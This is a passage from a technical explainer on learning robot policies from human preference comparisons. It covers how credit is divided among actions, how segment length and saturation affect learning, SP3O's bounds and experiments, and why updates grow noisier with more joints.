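In a two-step version of the drawer task, the hand in the preferred segment swings wide and then grasps the handle. In the rejected segment, it moves straight to the handle and then closes on air. With one column per action, in that order, the comparison's row is (1, 1, −1, −1). The change (1, −1, 0, 0) gives credit to the swing and takes the same amount from the grasp. Its product with the row is 1 − 1 = 0, so the loss doesn't change.

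Probabilities must sum to 1, which limits these changes but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the robot has only two options at the start, "straight" and "swing", and both lead to the same state beside the handle, where it again has two options, "grasp" and "close on air". Suppose 75% of viewers prefer "swing, grasp" to "straight, close on air". All three policies below predict that share exactly. The last column shows what each predicts when "straight, grasp" is compared with "swing, grasp".

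| Explanation | Swing wide | Move straight | Grasp | Close on air | Prefer "swing, grasp" to "straight, close on air" | Prefer "straight, grasp" to "swing, grasp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grasp was good | 25% | 75% | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| The swing was good | 90% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Both were equally good | 63% | 37% | 63% | 37% | 75% | 37% |

Asking a million more people about the original pair would measure the 75% more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit.

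The main CPL experiment left far more room for such ambiguity. Its 20,000 segments of 64 steps contain 1.28 million recorded actions, and a continuously moving arm almost never repeats one exactly. If every recorded action has its own column, 10,000 comparisons can determine at most 10,000 independent combinations of them. At least 1.27 million directions of change remain free, before the sum-to-1 rule and the neural network restrict them.

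Unrecorded actions add to the problem. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where the data compare only the first two and each wins half the time. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve the lowest possible loss, but so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), because the first two actions are still equally likely. A robot with the second policy would choose the third action 80% of the time, although no viewer has judged it. If the first action wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the second action's probability approaches zero, and the implied advantages become infinite.

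### What narrows the choice

An action's credit is easier to identify when the action appears alongside different actions. In the two-step task, comparing "straight, grasp" with "swing, grasp" adds the row (−1, 0, 1, 0). The product of this row and the change (1, −1, 0, 0) is −1, so moving credit from the grasp to the swing now changes the loss. If 75% of viewers prefer the straight approach, only the first policy in the table fits both results. But if every recorded swing comes before a grasp and every grasp follows a swing, no number of labels can separate the credit for the two actions.

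Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from a fixed set of compared trajectories. In general, the recordings must cover the good trajectories as wholes. The paper proves that in some tasks, a substantial error remains however many comparisons the learner receives, even when the recordings contain the optimal policy's actions often enough at each step.

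Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a more favourable result. Data that covers the individual actions is enough for a method that fits a reward function and a value function to the comparisons. Different assumptions probably explain much of the contrast. Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in a pair come from a single policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, so the same action naturally appears alongside different ones. Zhan and colleagues allow arbitrary collections of trajectories, in which a good action may always appear alongside the same bad one.

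Ren and Xie also examine how many more trajectories a learner needs when it doesn't see the reward for each step. With one score per trajectory, the worst-case number grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, H. The known lower bound when the learner sees every reward is H³. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on H as their guarantee for scores. It assumes that a trajectory's value is the sum of its steps' rewards. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step is right, and the label records only success or failure, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, which is about a million for 20 critical steps. Nearly all of those trajectories fail, and a failure doesn't show how many of the steps were right.

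These guarantees don't cover CPL, which has no value function to link the steps. CPL depends on the neural network to treat similar states alike. If the network responds in nearly the same way to two hand positions a millimetre apart, a grasp from one position and a grasp from the other act like a single action that appears alongside two different sets of actions. This can remove much of the ambiguity, but the network may also group movements that differ in an important way, such as a grasp that holds and one that slips.

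CPL's bias regulariser, which multiplies the rejected segment's score by λ, breaks the tie in the three-action example. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss per comparison is 0.88 for the policy that keeps to the two recorded actions and 1.43 for the one that favours the unseen action. But the regulariser doesn't help divide credit within a segment. It changes the two-step row from (1, 1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5), whose product with (1, −1, 0, 0) is still zero.

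### More comparisons per segment

Labelling more pairs from the same recordings can also help. In their main Meta-World experiment, Hejna and colleagues used each segment in a single comparison. They repeated the experiment with only 2,500 segments and *all-pairs labelling*, in which a program labels every possible pair. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | Input | 20,000 segments, one comparison each | 2,500 segments, all pairs |
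|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | state | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| P-IQL | state | 63.1 | 56.2 |
| CPL | camera images | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| P-IQL | camera images | 64.9 | 61.5 |

On average, CPL did almost as well with an eighth of the recordings, while P-IQL lost seven points with state inputs. Results varied widely between tasks. With state inputs, using the smaller dataset with all pairs labelled raised CPL's success on the drawer task from 79% to 84%, but lowered it from 81% to 70% on the task of sweeping an object into a hole.

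In another test, Hejna and colleagues kept 5,000 segments fixed and increased the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except sliding a plate. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse. On the door task, its reward model fitted the labels almost perfectly at 2 comparisons per segment but not at 16. The team had tuned all methods for 10,000 comparisons, the smallest number in this test, so better tuning might have helped P-IQL. The total number of labels also rose eightfold, so the test can't separate the effect of reusing segments from that of having more labels.

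Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL improves with more pairs because a larger set contains more informative contrasts. Labelling all pairs of 2,500 segments produces about 3.1 million labels, but each row of the comparison matrix is the difference between two of those segments, so at most 2,499 rows can be linearly independent. The additional labels place each segment more accurately in the ranking, but they can't divide credit between two actions that always occur together.

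The extra comparisons do put the segments on a common scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that comparisons identify the relative rewards of trajectories, but the proof assumes that a chain of comparisons connects every trajectory to every other. Isolated pairs form no such chain, so they show which segment won each pair but not how the winners compare. Labelling all pairs connects every segment, which gives a network a better chance of learning which movements the high-ranking segments have in common.

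People could not label 3.1 million pairs, which would take one person about 145 days without a break at four seconds each. A sorting procedure could rank 2,500 segments with about 25,000 comparisons if the answers were always consistent, but that is still more than twice as many comparisons as the 20,000-segment dataset contains.

### Keeping several explanations open

CPL ends up with one policy even when many fit the comparisons. Dueling Posterior Sampling, the 2019 method by Novoseller and colleagues, instead keeps a probability distribution over the possible step rewards. It begins with a Gaussian distribution in which every reward has mean 0 and the same variance, 1/λ (this λ is unrelated to CPL's). Each comparison contributes a row of visit-count differences, as in the matrix above, and a label of +½ or −½. If X contains the rows, y the labels and σ² is the assumed noise variance, the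 updated distribution has mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$\mu=(X^\top X+\sigma^2\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad \Sigma=\sigma^2(X^\top X+\sigma^2\lambda I)^{-1}$$

For the single row (1, 1, −1, −1), with λ and σ² set to 1, the estimated reward becomes +0.1 for the swing and the grasp and −0.1 for the two rejected actions, so the average estimate divides credit equally, much as CPL does. But the covariance also measures the remaining uncertainty. The variance of the gap between the two segments' totals falls from 4 to 0.8, while the variance of the difference between the swing and the grasp stays at 2 because the comparison provided no information about it.

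The method uses this uncertainty to choose what to try next. It draws two sets of rewards from the distribution, pairs each with a sampled model of how actions change the state, and computes the best policy for each pair. It then runs both policies and asks a person which result is better. One draw might credit the grasp and the other the swing, so the robot may try combinations that help show which action deserves the credit. Novoseller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen policies converge to the optimal one. The proof assumes that attempts have a fixed length and that the probability of a preference rises linearly with the difference in total reward.

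In simulations with program-generated labels, the method performed nearly as well as an algorithm that received the true rewards. The largest test, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, had 100 states and three actions. Novoseller and colleagues also tried Gaussian processes, which assume that similar states and actions have similar rewards, and these often performed best. Gaussian processes could extend the idea to larger problems, but robot arm tasks are much larger than the ones tested. Dividing each of the 39 state numbers and four action numbers in Meta-World into just ten intervals would produce 10⁴³ combinations.

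Dueling Posterior Sampling also needs a robot that can keep trying things and a person who can keep answering. For fixed recordings, Zhan and colleagues propose a pessimistic algorithm. It collects all the reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the best one does, then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference behaviour across these functions. Finding that policy is computationally hard in general. In the two-step task with only the original comparison, a pessimistic learner would repeat the swing and the grasp, because that combination scores higher than the rejected segment under every explanation in the table. It would not combine the straight approach with the grasp, which is the best behaviour if the grasp deserves the credit but worse than the rejected segment if the swing does.

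## How does segment length change what can be learned?

Even when comparisons can identify the good actions, the number needed depends on segment length. One label on a long segment covers many actions, so it gives little information about each, but a person may not see enough in a very short segment to judge it.

### What one label reveals about one action

A simple model shows how fast the signal weakens as segments get longer. Suppose the advantages of all actions in both segments, measured against the policy that made the recordings, are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. Half of all actions are then better than average. Suppose also that the viewer always picks the segment with the larger total advantage.

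Take one action with advantage A, and let D be the total of its own segment minus the total of the other. D combines 2k independent advantages, so its variance is 2k. A is one of them, so the correlation between A and D is 1/√(2k). Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. An action in the preferred segment is therefore better than average with probability

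$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

| Segment length k | Chance that an action in the preferred segment is better than average | Comparisons needed to detect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 16 |
| 4 | 61.5% | 76 |
| 16 | 55.7% | about 310 |
| 64 | 52.8% | about 1,260 |

By symmetry, a segment that contains a better-than-average action wins with the same probability. If the neat approach to the drawer is a typical good action, the 64-step segments that contain it win 52.8% of their comparisons. A learner can distinguish that from chance once the 2.8-percentage-point excess equals two standard errors. The standard error after n comparisons is 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 1,260. For all but the shortest segments, the number of comparisons needed is roughly 20 times the segment length k.

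Segment length makes no difference if quality is constant within a segment. A walking robot may keep the same gait throughout a clip, so all k actions share one advantage and the viewer picks the segment with the better gait. An action in the preferred segment is then better than average 75% of the time, whatever the length. Most tasks fall between this case and that of independent actions. If a 64-step drawer segment consists of an approach, a grasp, a pull and a hold, each 16 steps long and of uniform quality, it behaves like a segment of four independent actions, and an action in the preferred segment is better than average 61.5% of the time.

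Walking robots seem to be near the constant-quality end. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports tests of an offline preference-learning method on simulated walking tasks with segments of 200 and of 25 steps. The two lengths performed about equally in most cases, although the researchers had expected the longer segments to work better. They suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short stretch contains what matters for the preference. We can infer little from this about opening a drawer, where success may depend on a few steps of grasping.

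### Counting comparisons or counting viewed steps

Whether shorter segments are more efficient depends on which resource is limited. Each comparison shows two segments of k actions, so longer segments cover more actions per comparison but give a weaker signal about each one.

In this model, these effects nearly cancel, so segment length makes hardly any difference when the number of comparisons is fixed. For example, suppose the robot has 1,000 equally common kinds of action and viewers make 10,000 comparisons. With single-step segments, each kind appears 20 times and needs to appear 16 times, according to the table above. With 64-step segments, each kind appears 1,280 times and needs to appear 1,260 times.

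Shorter segments work much better if the number of viewed steps is fixed instead. With 20,000 steps, single-step segments still allow 10,000 comparisons, but 64-step segments allow only 156. Each kind of action appears 20 times either way, which is enough for single-step segments but far short of the 1,260 appearances that 64-step segments require.

Both halves of this fit what Christiano and colleagues saw in 2017, when longer clips helped more per clip and less per frame. The model predicts that long and short clips help equally per clip, so the advantage of longer clips probably comes from something the model leaves out, such as the context that helps a viewer understand the scene. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from several teachers' preferences, describes a similar test with the number of comparisons fixed at 300 per teacher. Segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps all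 worked, and the longer ones worked somewhat better. *LEMUR* also tentatively attributes this to context. The gain from longer segments was larger than the gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs to ask about.

A claim that one segment length is best needs to specify whether the experiment fixed the number of comparisons or the total number of steps viewed. Longer segments provide more footage when the number of comparisons is fixed, while shorter segments provide more labels when the number of steps is fixed.

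### Saturation: when the answer is a foregone conclusion

The model above has a viewer who never errs. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the viewer's choice is random, and its probability follows the logistic function μ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}), where x is the gap between the two scores. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends:

$$\mu'(x)=\frac{1}{e^{x}+e^{-x}+2}$$

The slope is 0.25 at x = 0, 0.007 at x = 5 and 0.00005 at x = 10. If one better action raises x from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. If the same action raises x from 10 to 11, the probability rises by only about 0.003 percentage points, too little to measure in practice. This flattening is called *saturation*. Long segments are prone to it because their scores are sums over many steps and can become large.

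In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out how much saturation hinders learning. Each attempt lasts H steps and is divided into m equal segments. After each segment, a rater gives a thumbs up with probability μ(x), where x is now that segment's total reward. Each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, so x can be as large as H·r_max/m. The learner estimates the reward for every combination of state and action, adds random noise to the estimates in order to explore, and follows the policy that would be best under the noisy estimates.

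Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cumulative regret, the total reward lost while learning. It contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big)$$

which comes from dividing by the square root of the slope where the curve is flattest. In their experiment, H was 100 and r_max was 0.5. The factor is then about 72 billion for one rating per attempt, 12 for ten ratings and 1.3 for a rating after every step.

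They also prove a lower bound, which applies to any algorithm: on some tasks the regret must grow at least as fast as

$$\exp\!\Big(\big(\tfrac12-c_0\big)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\Big)\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,mK}$$

Here K is the number of attempts, |𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions, and c₀ is a positive constant that can be arbitrarily small. The exponential factor therefore comes from the feedback, and no better algorithm could remove it. However, the proof holds only for large K. With one rating per attempt and the numbers above, K must exceed 10²¹. In practice, a learner given segments that long may never make progress.

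The lower bound also contains √m, which grows as the segments get shorter. For small c₀, the product of the two factors is lowest near m = H·r_max, where the largest possible total for a segment is about 1. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, this corresponds to two-step segments, and cutting them shorter would not lower the bound further.

In Du and colleagues' simulation, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased from 1 to 100. The task had nine states and five actions, and the learner made 30,000 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to large or continuous state spaces, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The same exponential factor appears in both its upper and lower bounds.

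If the rater instead reports each segment's total reward as a number, the leading term of the regret doesn't depend on m. Cutting an attempt into more segments gives the learner more numbers, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when the learner adds everything up to evaluate the whole attempt. Du and colleagues proved this for finite sets of states and actions, and Liu and colleagues for linear features. In both groups' simulations, the regret barely changed with m. So the exponential penalty on long segments comes from reducing each total to a yes or no, not from the summing alone.

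Liu and colleagues also asked whether a learner could do better by choosing where to cut. Their regret bound for segments of varying lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on increases with the sum

$$\sum_i\big(e^{\ell_i r_{\max}}+2+e^{-\ell_i r_{\max}}\big)$$

Each term grows at an increasing rate as its segment gets longer, so for a given number of segments the sum is smallest when they all have the same length. If r_max is 0.1, splitting 128 steps into two segments of 64 gives a sum of about 1,200. Splitting them into segments of 96 and 32 gives about 14,800, nearly all of it from the longer segment. In simulations with four and with six segments per attempt, equal lengths also gave the lowest regret.

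This finding is limited because it compares upper bounds under one standard style of analysis. Liu and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. They also assume the rater is equally reliable wherever the cuts fall, but a person might well find it easier to judge a complete grasp than the second half of an approach joined to the first half of a grasp.

These results all concern ratings of single segments, and comparisons of pairs saturate differently. Suppose two long segments have totals of 30 and 31. A rater who sees them separately will almost certainly give both a thumbs up, so the learner can't tell them apart. In a comparison, only the gap of 1 matters, and the better segment wins 73% of the time. Comparisons do saturate when the gap is large, as when an expert's segment is compared with a beginner's, but they still reveal which total is larger.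 In the opening example, the viewer's comparisons are completely saturated, yet the number the learner needs grows in proportion to k rather than exponentially. The exponential factor therefore probably overstates the harm that long segments do to a method such as CPL, at least when the segments in each pair are of similar quality.

### Why not compare single steps?

The points so far either favour short segments or are neutral. The main argument for longer segments is that an action's consequences are hard to foresee, and someone judging a very short clip has to imagine almost all of them.

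Viewer errors quickly erase the statistical advantage of short segments. In the opening example, a single-step comparison must be repeated 16 times to reveal a good action if the viewer is always right. If the viewer is right only 55% of the time, segments with a good action win 52.5% of comparisons, and the number of repetitions needed rises to 1,600. That is more than a 64-step segment needs with a perfect viewer, although real viewers also make mistakes on 64-step segments.

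Games offer some evidence that short clips confuse people. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, human labels usually worked about as well as program-generated ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers suggest that short clips of that game are hard to evaluate. They also found that longer clips were often easier to compare than single frames.

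A program that labels by reward sums has a related difficulty with short segments, because it counts only the rewards inside each segment and not what the actions lead to later. Suppose an attempt lasts 500 steps and the only reward is a 1 when the drawer opens. Even if every attempt succeeds, only about one 64-step segment in eight contains that moment. In 22% of random pairs, exactly one segment contains it, so the label is informative. The rest are ties. With single steps, only 0.4% of pairs get an informative label. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties were fairly common in games with rare rewards, but that using clips instead of single states kept them from becoming a large majority.

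Labels computed under the regret model hide this problem. Hejna and colleagues labelled pairs with a program that used a trained expert's value estimates, so it could score the long-run effect of one step as easily as that of 64 steps. Such simulations will tend to make short segments look better than they would be with human viewers.

### SP3O: a trade-off between forecasting and footage

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) expresses both sides of the argument in one formula. SP3O is a direct method that keeps collecting new behaviour and new comparisons as the policy improves, whereas CPL learns from fixed recordings.

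Its model of the viewer lies between the partial-return model and the regret model. The viewer adds up the rewards in the clip and, at the last step, guesses how much reward will follow:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\gamma^{t-1}r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{k-1}\big(Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_k,a_k)+\xi\big)$$

Here π_ref, the *reference policy*, is the policy that produced the clip. Q is the expected reward from the last action onwards if the robot continues in the same way, and ξ is the error in the viewer's guess, which lies between −ν and ν. Like the regret model, this model can distinguish a hand on the handle from a hand drifting away when neither clip contains any reward. But the regret model requires the viewer to know what the best possible policy would do. Assmus and colleagues think it more realistic that people extrapolate from the behaviour they have just watched.

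The segment length k determines how much of the score depends on the guess. In a single-step segment, the whole score is a guess. With γ = 0.95, the guess's weight falls to 4% after 64 steps.

SP3O estimates the gap between two segments by collecting many viewers' preferences on the same pair and inverting the logistic function. If 41 of 50 viewers (82%) prefer one segment, the estimated gap is log(0.82/0.18) = 1.5. The policy update multiplies this gap by the importance ratios of all the actions in both segments, a product that gets noisier as segments get longer. At the start of each round, when the policy is still the one that generated the segments, every ratio is 1, and the update raises the log-probability of every action in the preferred segment with the same weight. SP3O therefore spreads credit within a segment as evenly as CPL does, and can make credit more specific only by using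 shorter segments.

Does cutting attempts into pieces distort what the robot learns? Assmus and colleagues prove that, on average, it need not. They define an artificial task, the *segment MDP* (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task). Each attempt in it lasts only k steps. It begins in a state where one of the segments might begin, and its last step pays Q, the reward that the reference policy would go on to earn. Their theorem relates the policy gradients of the two tasks:

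$$\nabla J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{k}}\,\nabla J_{\text{seg}}(\pi)\qquad\text{when }\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

J is the expected reward in the original task, and J_seg is the expected reward in the segment MDP. The gradients of J and J_seg point in the same direction and differ only in magnitude. The proof uses the fact that a policy gradient depends on how often the robot visits each state, with later visits discounted, and on the Q-value of each action there. Giving Q as the reward at the last step makes the Q-values match, and the choice of starting states does the same for the visit frequencies.

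For SP3O, this also resolves the concern about segments that start in different states. Its model doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a hand that begins next to the handle gets undeserved credit. But none of the actions in the segment caused that starting state, so the undeserved credit averages out to zero over many segments, though it still adds noise. The theorem holds only while the policy matches the reference policy, but SP3O makes several updates before it collects new clips.

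The theorem alone gives no reason to prefer one length to another. For that, Assmus and colleagues bound the error in estimating the policy's value in the segment MDP. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewers watch N steps in total, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{k-1}\nu$$

The first term grows with k because the same footage yields fewer segments when they are longer, and an average over fewer segments is less precise. The second term shrinks with k because the viewer's guess matters less. The next table gives the bound for γ = 0.95, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05. With this γ, the largest possible value of a state is 20, so ν = 5 means viewers may misjudge the future by up to a quarter of that.

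| Segment length k | Error bound, N = 20,000 | Error bound, N = 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.27 | 5.14 |
| 20 | 3.10 | 2.49 |
| 50 | 2.33 | 1.37 |
| 70 | 2.42 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 3.84 | 1.92 |

With 20,000 viewed steps, the bound is lowest near a segment length of k = 50, and with 80,000 it is lowest near 70. More footage keeps the averages precise even when segments are longer, and longer segments reduce the reliance on guesses. The bound rises only a little when segments are somewhat too long, but it rises a lot when they are much too short.

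The result depends on holding the number of viewed steps N fixed. If the number of comparisons n is fixed instead, substituting N = 2kn cancels the k in the first term, and the bound only improves as segments get longer.

The bound leaves out several things that matter for credit assignment. It measures the error in the policy's overall value, which can be small even when the credit for individual actions is badly wrong. It also assumes that the learner can observe each segment's score as a number, so it does not account for saturation or the limited information in a yes-or-no answer. Finally, ν is the same for every segment length, although a person who has watched two seconds of a movement can presumably predict its outcome better than one who has seen a single frame.

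### How SP3O performed on simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues tested segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps on three simulated robots: a four-legged walker (Ant), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and a swimmer. They tested SP3O against three methods that need no reward model and compare whole attempts: online DPO, P3O and ZPG. Each method started from a random policy and made 100 updates, using ten new attempts per update. SP3O's pairs contained the same total number of steps as those of online DPO and P3O. The researchers also varied the length of an attempt and repeated every test 100 times.

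| Robot | SP3O as attempts get longer | Methods that compare whole attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | improves | online DPO improves, P3O stays level, ZPG gets worse |
| HalfCheetah | stays level | P3O stays level, online DPO and ZPG get worse |
| Swimmer | improves | all three get worse |

The measure was the average reward per step. With the longest attempts, at least one of the three segment lengths beat every competitor on every robot. This is good evidence that comparing segments works better than comparing very long attempts, but weaker evidence for any particular length, because choosing the best of three after the fact slightly favors SP3O. All three tasks are also forms of locomotion, where quality tends to be steady within a segment, and none requires the robot to grasp an object.

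A second experiment tested the trade-off directly. Assmus and colleagues used HalfCheetah with attempts of 1,000 steps and tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps in increments of 5. They tested each length at six budgets, ranging from one-sixteenth to twice the number of viewed steps in the main experiment, and repeated each combination 4,000 times. The best length increased with the budget, as the error bound predicts.

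The simulated viewer in these experiments estimated future reward using the reward the robot went on to collect in the same attempt. This estimate could be wrong because of luck, but never because the viewer misunderstood the scene, so the experiments don't test whether people can foresee consequences from a five-step clip. Assmus and colleagues also scaled the scores so that a given difference in average reward produced about the same probability of a preference whether the viewer compared segments or whole attempts of any length. This is a fair way to compare the methods, but it prevented saturation from putting the longer attempts at a disadvantage.

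The number of answers is a bigger obstacle. The program answered 50 times for each pair because SP3O requires the share of viewers who prefer each segment. Ten attempts of 1,000 steps form 45 pairs, or 90,000 viewed steps. The same footage makes 900 pairs of 50-step segments, which require 45,000 answers for one update and 4.5 million for a full training run. At four seconds per answer, that would take 5,000 hours. Five-step segments would require ten times as many answers. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with about 700 answers.

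Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get. They suggest using fixed rules or an AI system as the judge, or training a model to predict preferences. But they note that a preference model might bring back some of the problems of a reward model, and SP3O was designed to work without a reward model.

### Which clip lengths can people judge?

The best segment length for human viewers depends on how long people take to answer and how often they are right, and SP3O's simulations can't provide either.

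The main evidence on how long comparisons take is still Christiano and colleagues' 2017 finding that raters need a while to work out what even a short clip shows. Suppose this takes two seconds and the two clips then play side by side at 25 steps per second. Comparing two 200-step clips takes 10 seconds, two 50-step clips 4 seconds, and two single frames about 2 seconds. Cutting clips from 200 steps to 50 lets a person make two and a half times as many comparisons per hour. Cutting them from 50 steps to 1 only roughly doubles the number again.

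In the model of independent advantages, that last cut would give the learner about 2.4 times as much evidence per hour. The gain would vanish if the cut also lowered the viewer's accuracy from 100% to about 82%. A drop that large seems quite likely for a single frame of a robot arm, though this is a guess.

Researchers have mostly chosen clip lengths by judgement. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated single clips of a simulated hopping robot. The team capped the clips at 200 steps because 50 were too few to assess the hopping properly, and much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. Clips of bad hopping were often shorter because the robot fell over, so a clip's length gave raters a hint about its quality. For the study's simulated reaching arm, 50 steps were enough because they covered a whole attempt.

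Other teams have used shorter clips. *S-EPOA* (2024) used 50-step clips lasting 1.5 seconds in its human tests. *STAIR* (2025) used 20-step clips of about a second in one test and 50-step clips of about two seconds in another. At these speeds, the 64-step segments common in Meta-World experiments would last two to three seconds. In both papers, the researchers labelled the clips themselves and knew the tasks well, so a newcomer might need more time or more context.

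None of these studies reports how often viewers agreed with one another at different clip lengths, the measurement that would help most in choosing a length. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes the choice of length as a challenge and suggests letting trainers adjust it or letting the algorithm shorten the clips when it needs finer feedback. An adjustable length makes sense for a task like opening a drawer, because two seconds may be plenty for judging a grasp, but a viewer might need longer to see where a slow approach is heading.

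The segments used to update the policy can also differ in length from those a person watches. Taranovic and colleagues found in tests that success fell when they shortened only the segments used for the update.

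## Why are the updates noisy, and why do more joints make it worse?

An action is a list of numbers, one for each direction or joint the robot controls. When the viewer prefers a segment, a direct loss credits every number in its actions, including those that had nothing to do with the viewer's choice. Those irrelevant numbers add random noise to the update. There are more of them when segments are longer or the robot has more joints, so the updates are noisier.

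### The size of the noise

*Gradient variance* measures how much the computed direction of an update changes from one sample of data to another. To calculate it, take a Gaussian policy that outputs an average action m(s) of d numbers and adds random variation with standard deviation η to each. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of an action and its gradient are

$$\log\pi(a|s)=-\frac{\lVert a-m(s)\rVert^2}{2\eta^2},\qquad \nabla_{m}\log\pi(a|s)=\frac{a-m(s)}{\eta^2}$$

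If the recorded action came from this policy, a − m(s) is random noise. Each of its d components has variance η², so the gradient's expected squared length is dη²/η⁴ = d/η². Each step's gradient has mean zero regardless of what happened earlier, so the sum of the gradients over k steps has expected squared length kd/η².

The Meta-World arm takes four numbers per step, so kd is 256 for a 64-step segment. A standard simulated humanoid takes 17, so kd is 1,088 for a segment of the same length. If the viewer's preference depended only on the gripper force at the moment the hand closed on the handle, that number would account for about 1/256 of the squared gradient for the arm. One equally decisive number would account for about 1/1,088 for the humanoid. The rest of the gradient makes incidental movements more or less likely, such as holding the wrist slightly high.

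Averaging over many comparisons reduces this noise. Suppose the two segments in each pair pass through the same states, the viewer always prefers the firmer grip, and every comparison has the same weight. The larger of two random grip forces exceeds the smaller by 1.13η on average, so the useful part of the update averages 1.13/η. Each of the other numbers gets a random push with variance 2/η². The random pushes, taken together, shrink to the size of the useful one after

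$$n\approx\frac{2kd}{1.13^2}\approx 1.6\,kd$$

comparisons. That is about 400 for the arm and 1,700 for the humanoid. The noise would be harmless if the other numbers really didn't matter, but a humanoid needs its other joints to stay upright.

The spread η cancels out of this count because a smaller spread enlarges the useful push and the random ones by the same factor. CPL's recordings come from a different policy, but the noise in its updates also grows with kd. Hejna and colleagues added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each action number while recording. With their squared-distance loss, this variation alone gives the gradient of a 64-step segment an expected squared size of 92.

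Chance also affects how much weight each comparison gets. In CPL the weight is α(1 − P), where P depends on the gap between the two segments' summed log-probabilities. For segments drawn from the Gaussian policy, that gap has a standard deviation of √(kd), or 16 for the arm and 33 for the humanoid. If α is 1, a gap of 16 puts P within about a ten-millionth of 0 or 1, so chance would give roughly half the comparisons full weight at the start and the other half almost none.

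A smaller α fixes much of this. At α = 0.1, the typical gaps shrink to 1.6 and 3.3. Hejna and colleagues tried α values of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 on the drawer task, and CPL generally worked with all three. Another remedy is a *reference policy*, here a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The loss subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities from the current policy's. Every gap then starts at zero, so every comparison starts with the same weight.

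### One bit for thousands of numbers

A pair of 64-step segments contains 512 action numbers for the arm and 2,176 for the humanoid, but the label adds at most one bit. A single humanoid segment has 1,088 action numbers, so deciding independently whether each should go up or down takes 1,088 bits, which requires at least 1,088 comparisons.

The problem is much easier if only one number matters. Identifying that number among 1,088, and its direction, takes about 11 bits. For either robot, a learner that checked each number separately against the labels would usually find it after about 30 comparisons. A direct loss instead moves all 1,088 numbers at once and relies on averaging to cancel the irrelevant changes, so some of the noise comes from the update rule rather than a shortage of information. Real preferences depend on several numbers, and on different ones in different states, so a good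 learner would probably need well over 30 comparisons.

### When the policy has moved on

Methods that reuse recordings from an earlier version of the policy can have a further source of noise, the *importance ratios* they multiply by to correct for the change in policy. Each ratio is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The ratio for a whole segment is the product of the ratios of all its actions, as in SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues.

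A ratio averages 1 over the recorded data. If each has variance v and they are independent, the product over k steps has variance

$$(1+v)^k-1$$

With v = 0.01, the variance is 0.05 after 5 steps, 0.64 after 50 and 6.3 after 200. At 200 steps, a few segments with huge ratios dominate the average, so 1,000 segments are about as informative as 137 equally weighted ones.

More joints increase v. Suppose training shifts the mean of each action number by a twentieth of its standard deviation. Then v is about 0.01 for the arm, which has four action numbers, and 0.043 for the humanoid, which has 17. After 50 steps, the variance of the product is 0.64 for the arm and more than 7 for the humanoid.

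CPL avoids this problem because its loss needs no importance ratios.

The usual remedy for unstable ratios is *clipping*, which replaces any ratio outside a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, with the nearest limit. SP3O clips each step's ratio before multiplying. The product can still be large over a long segment, since fifty ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100.

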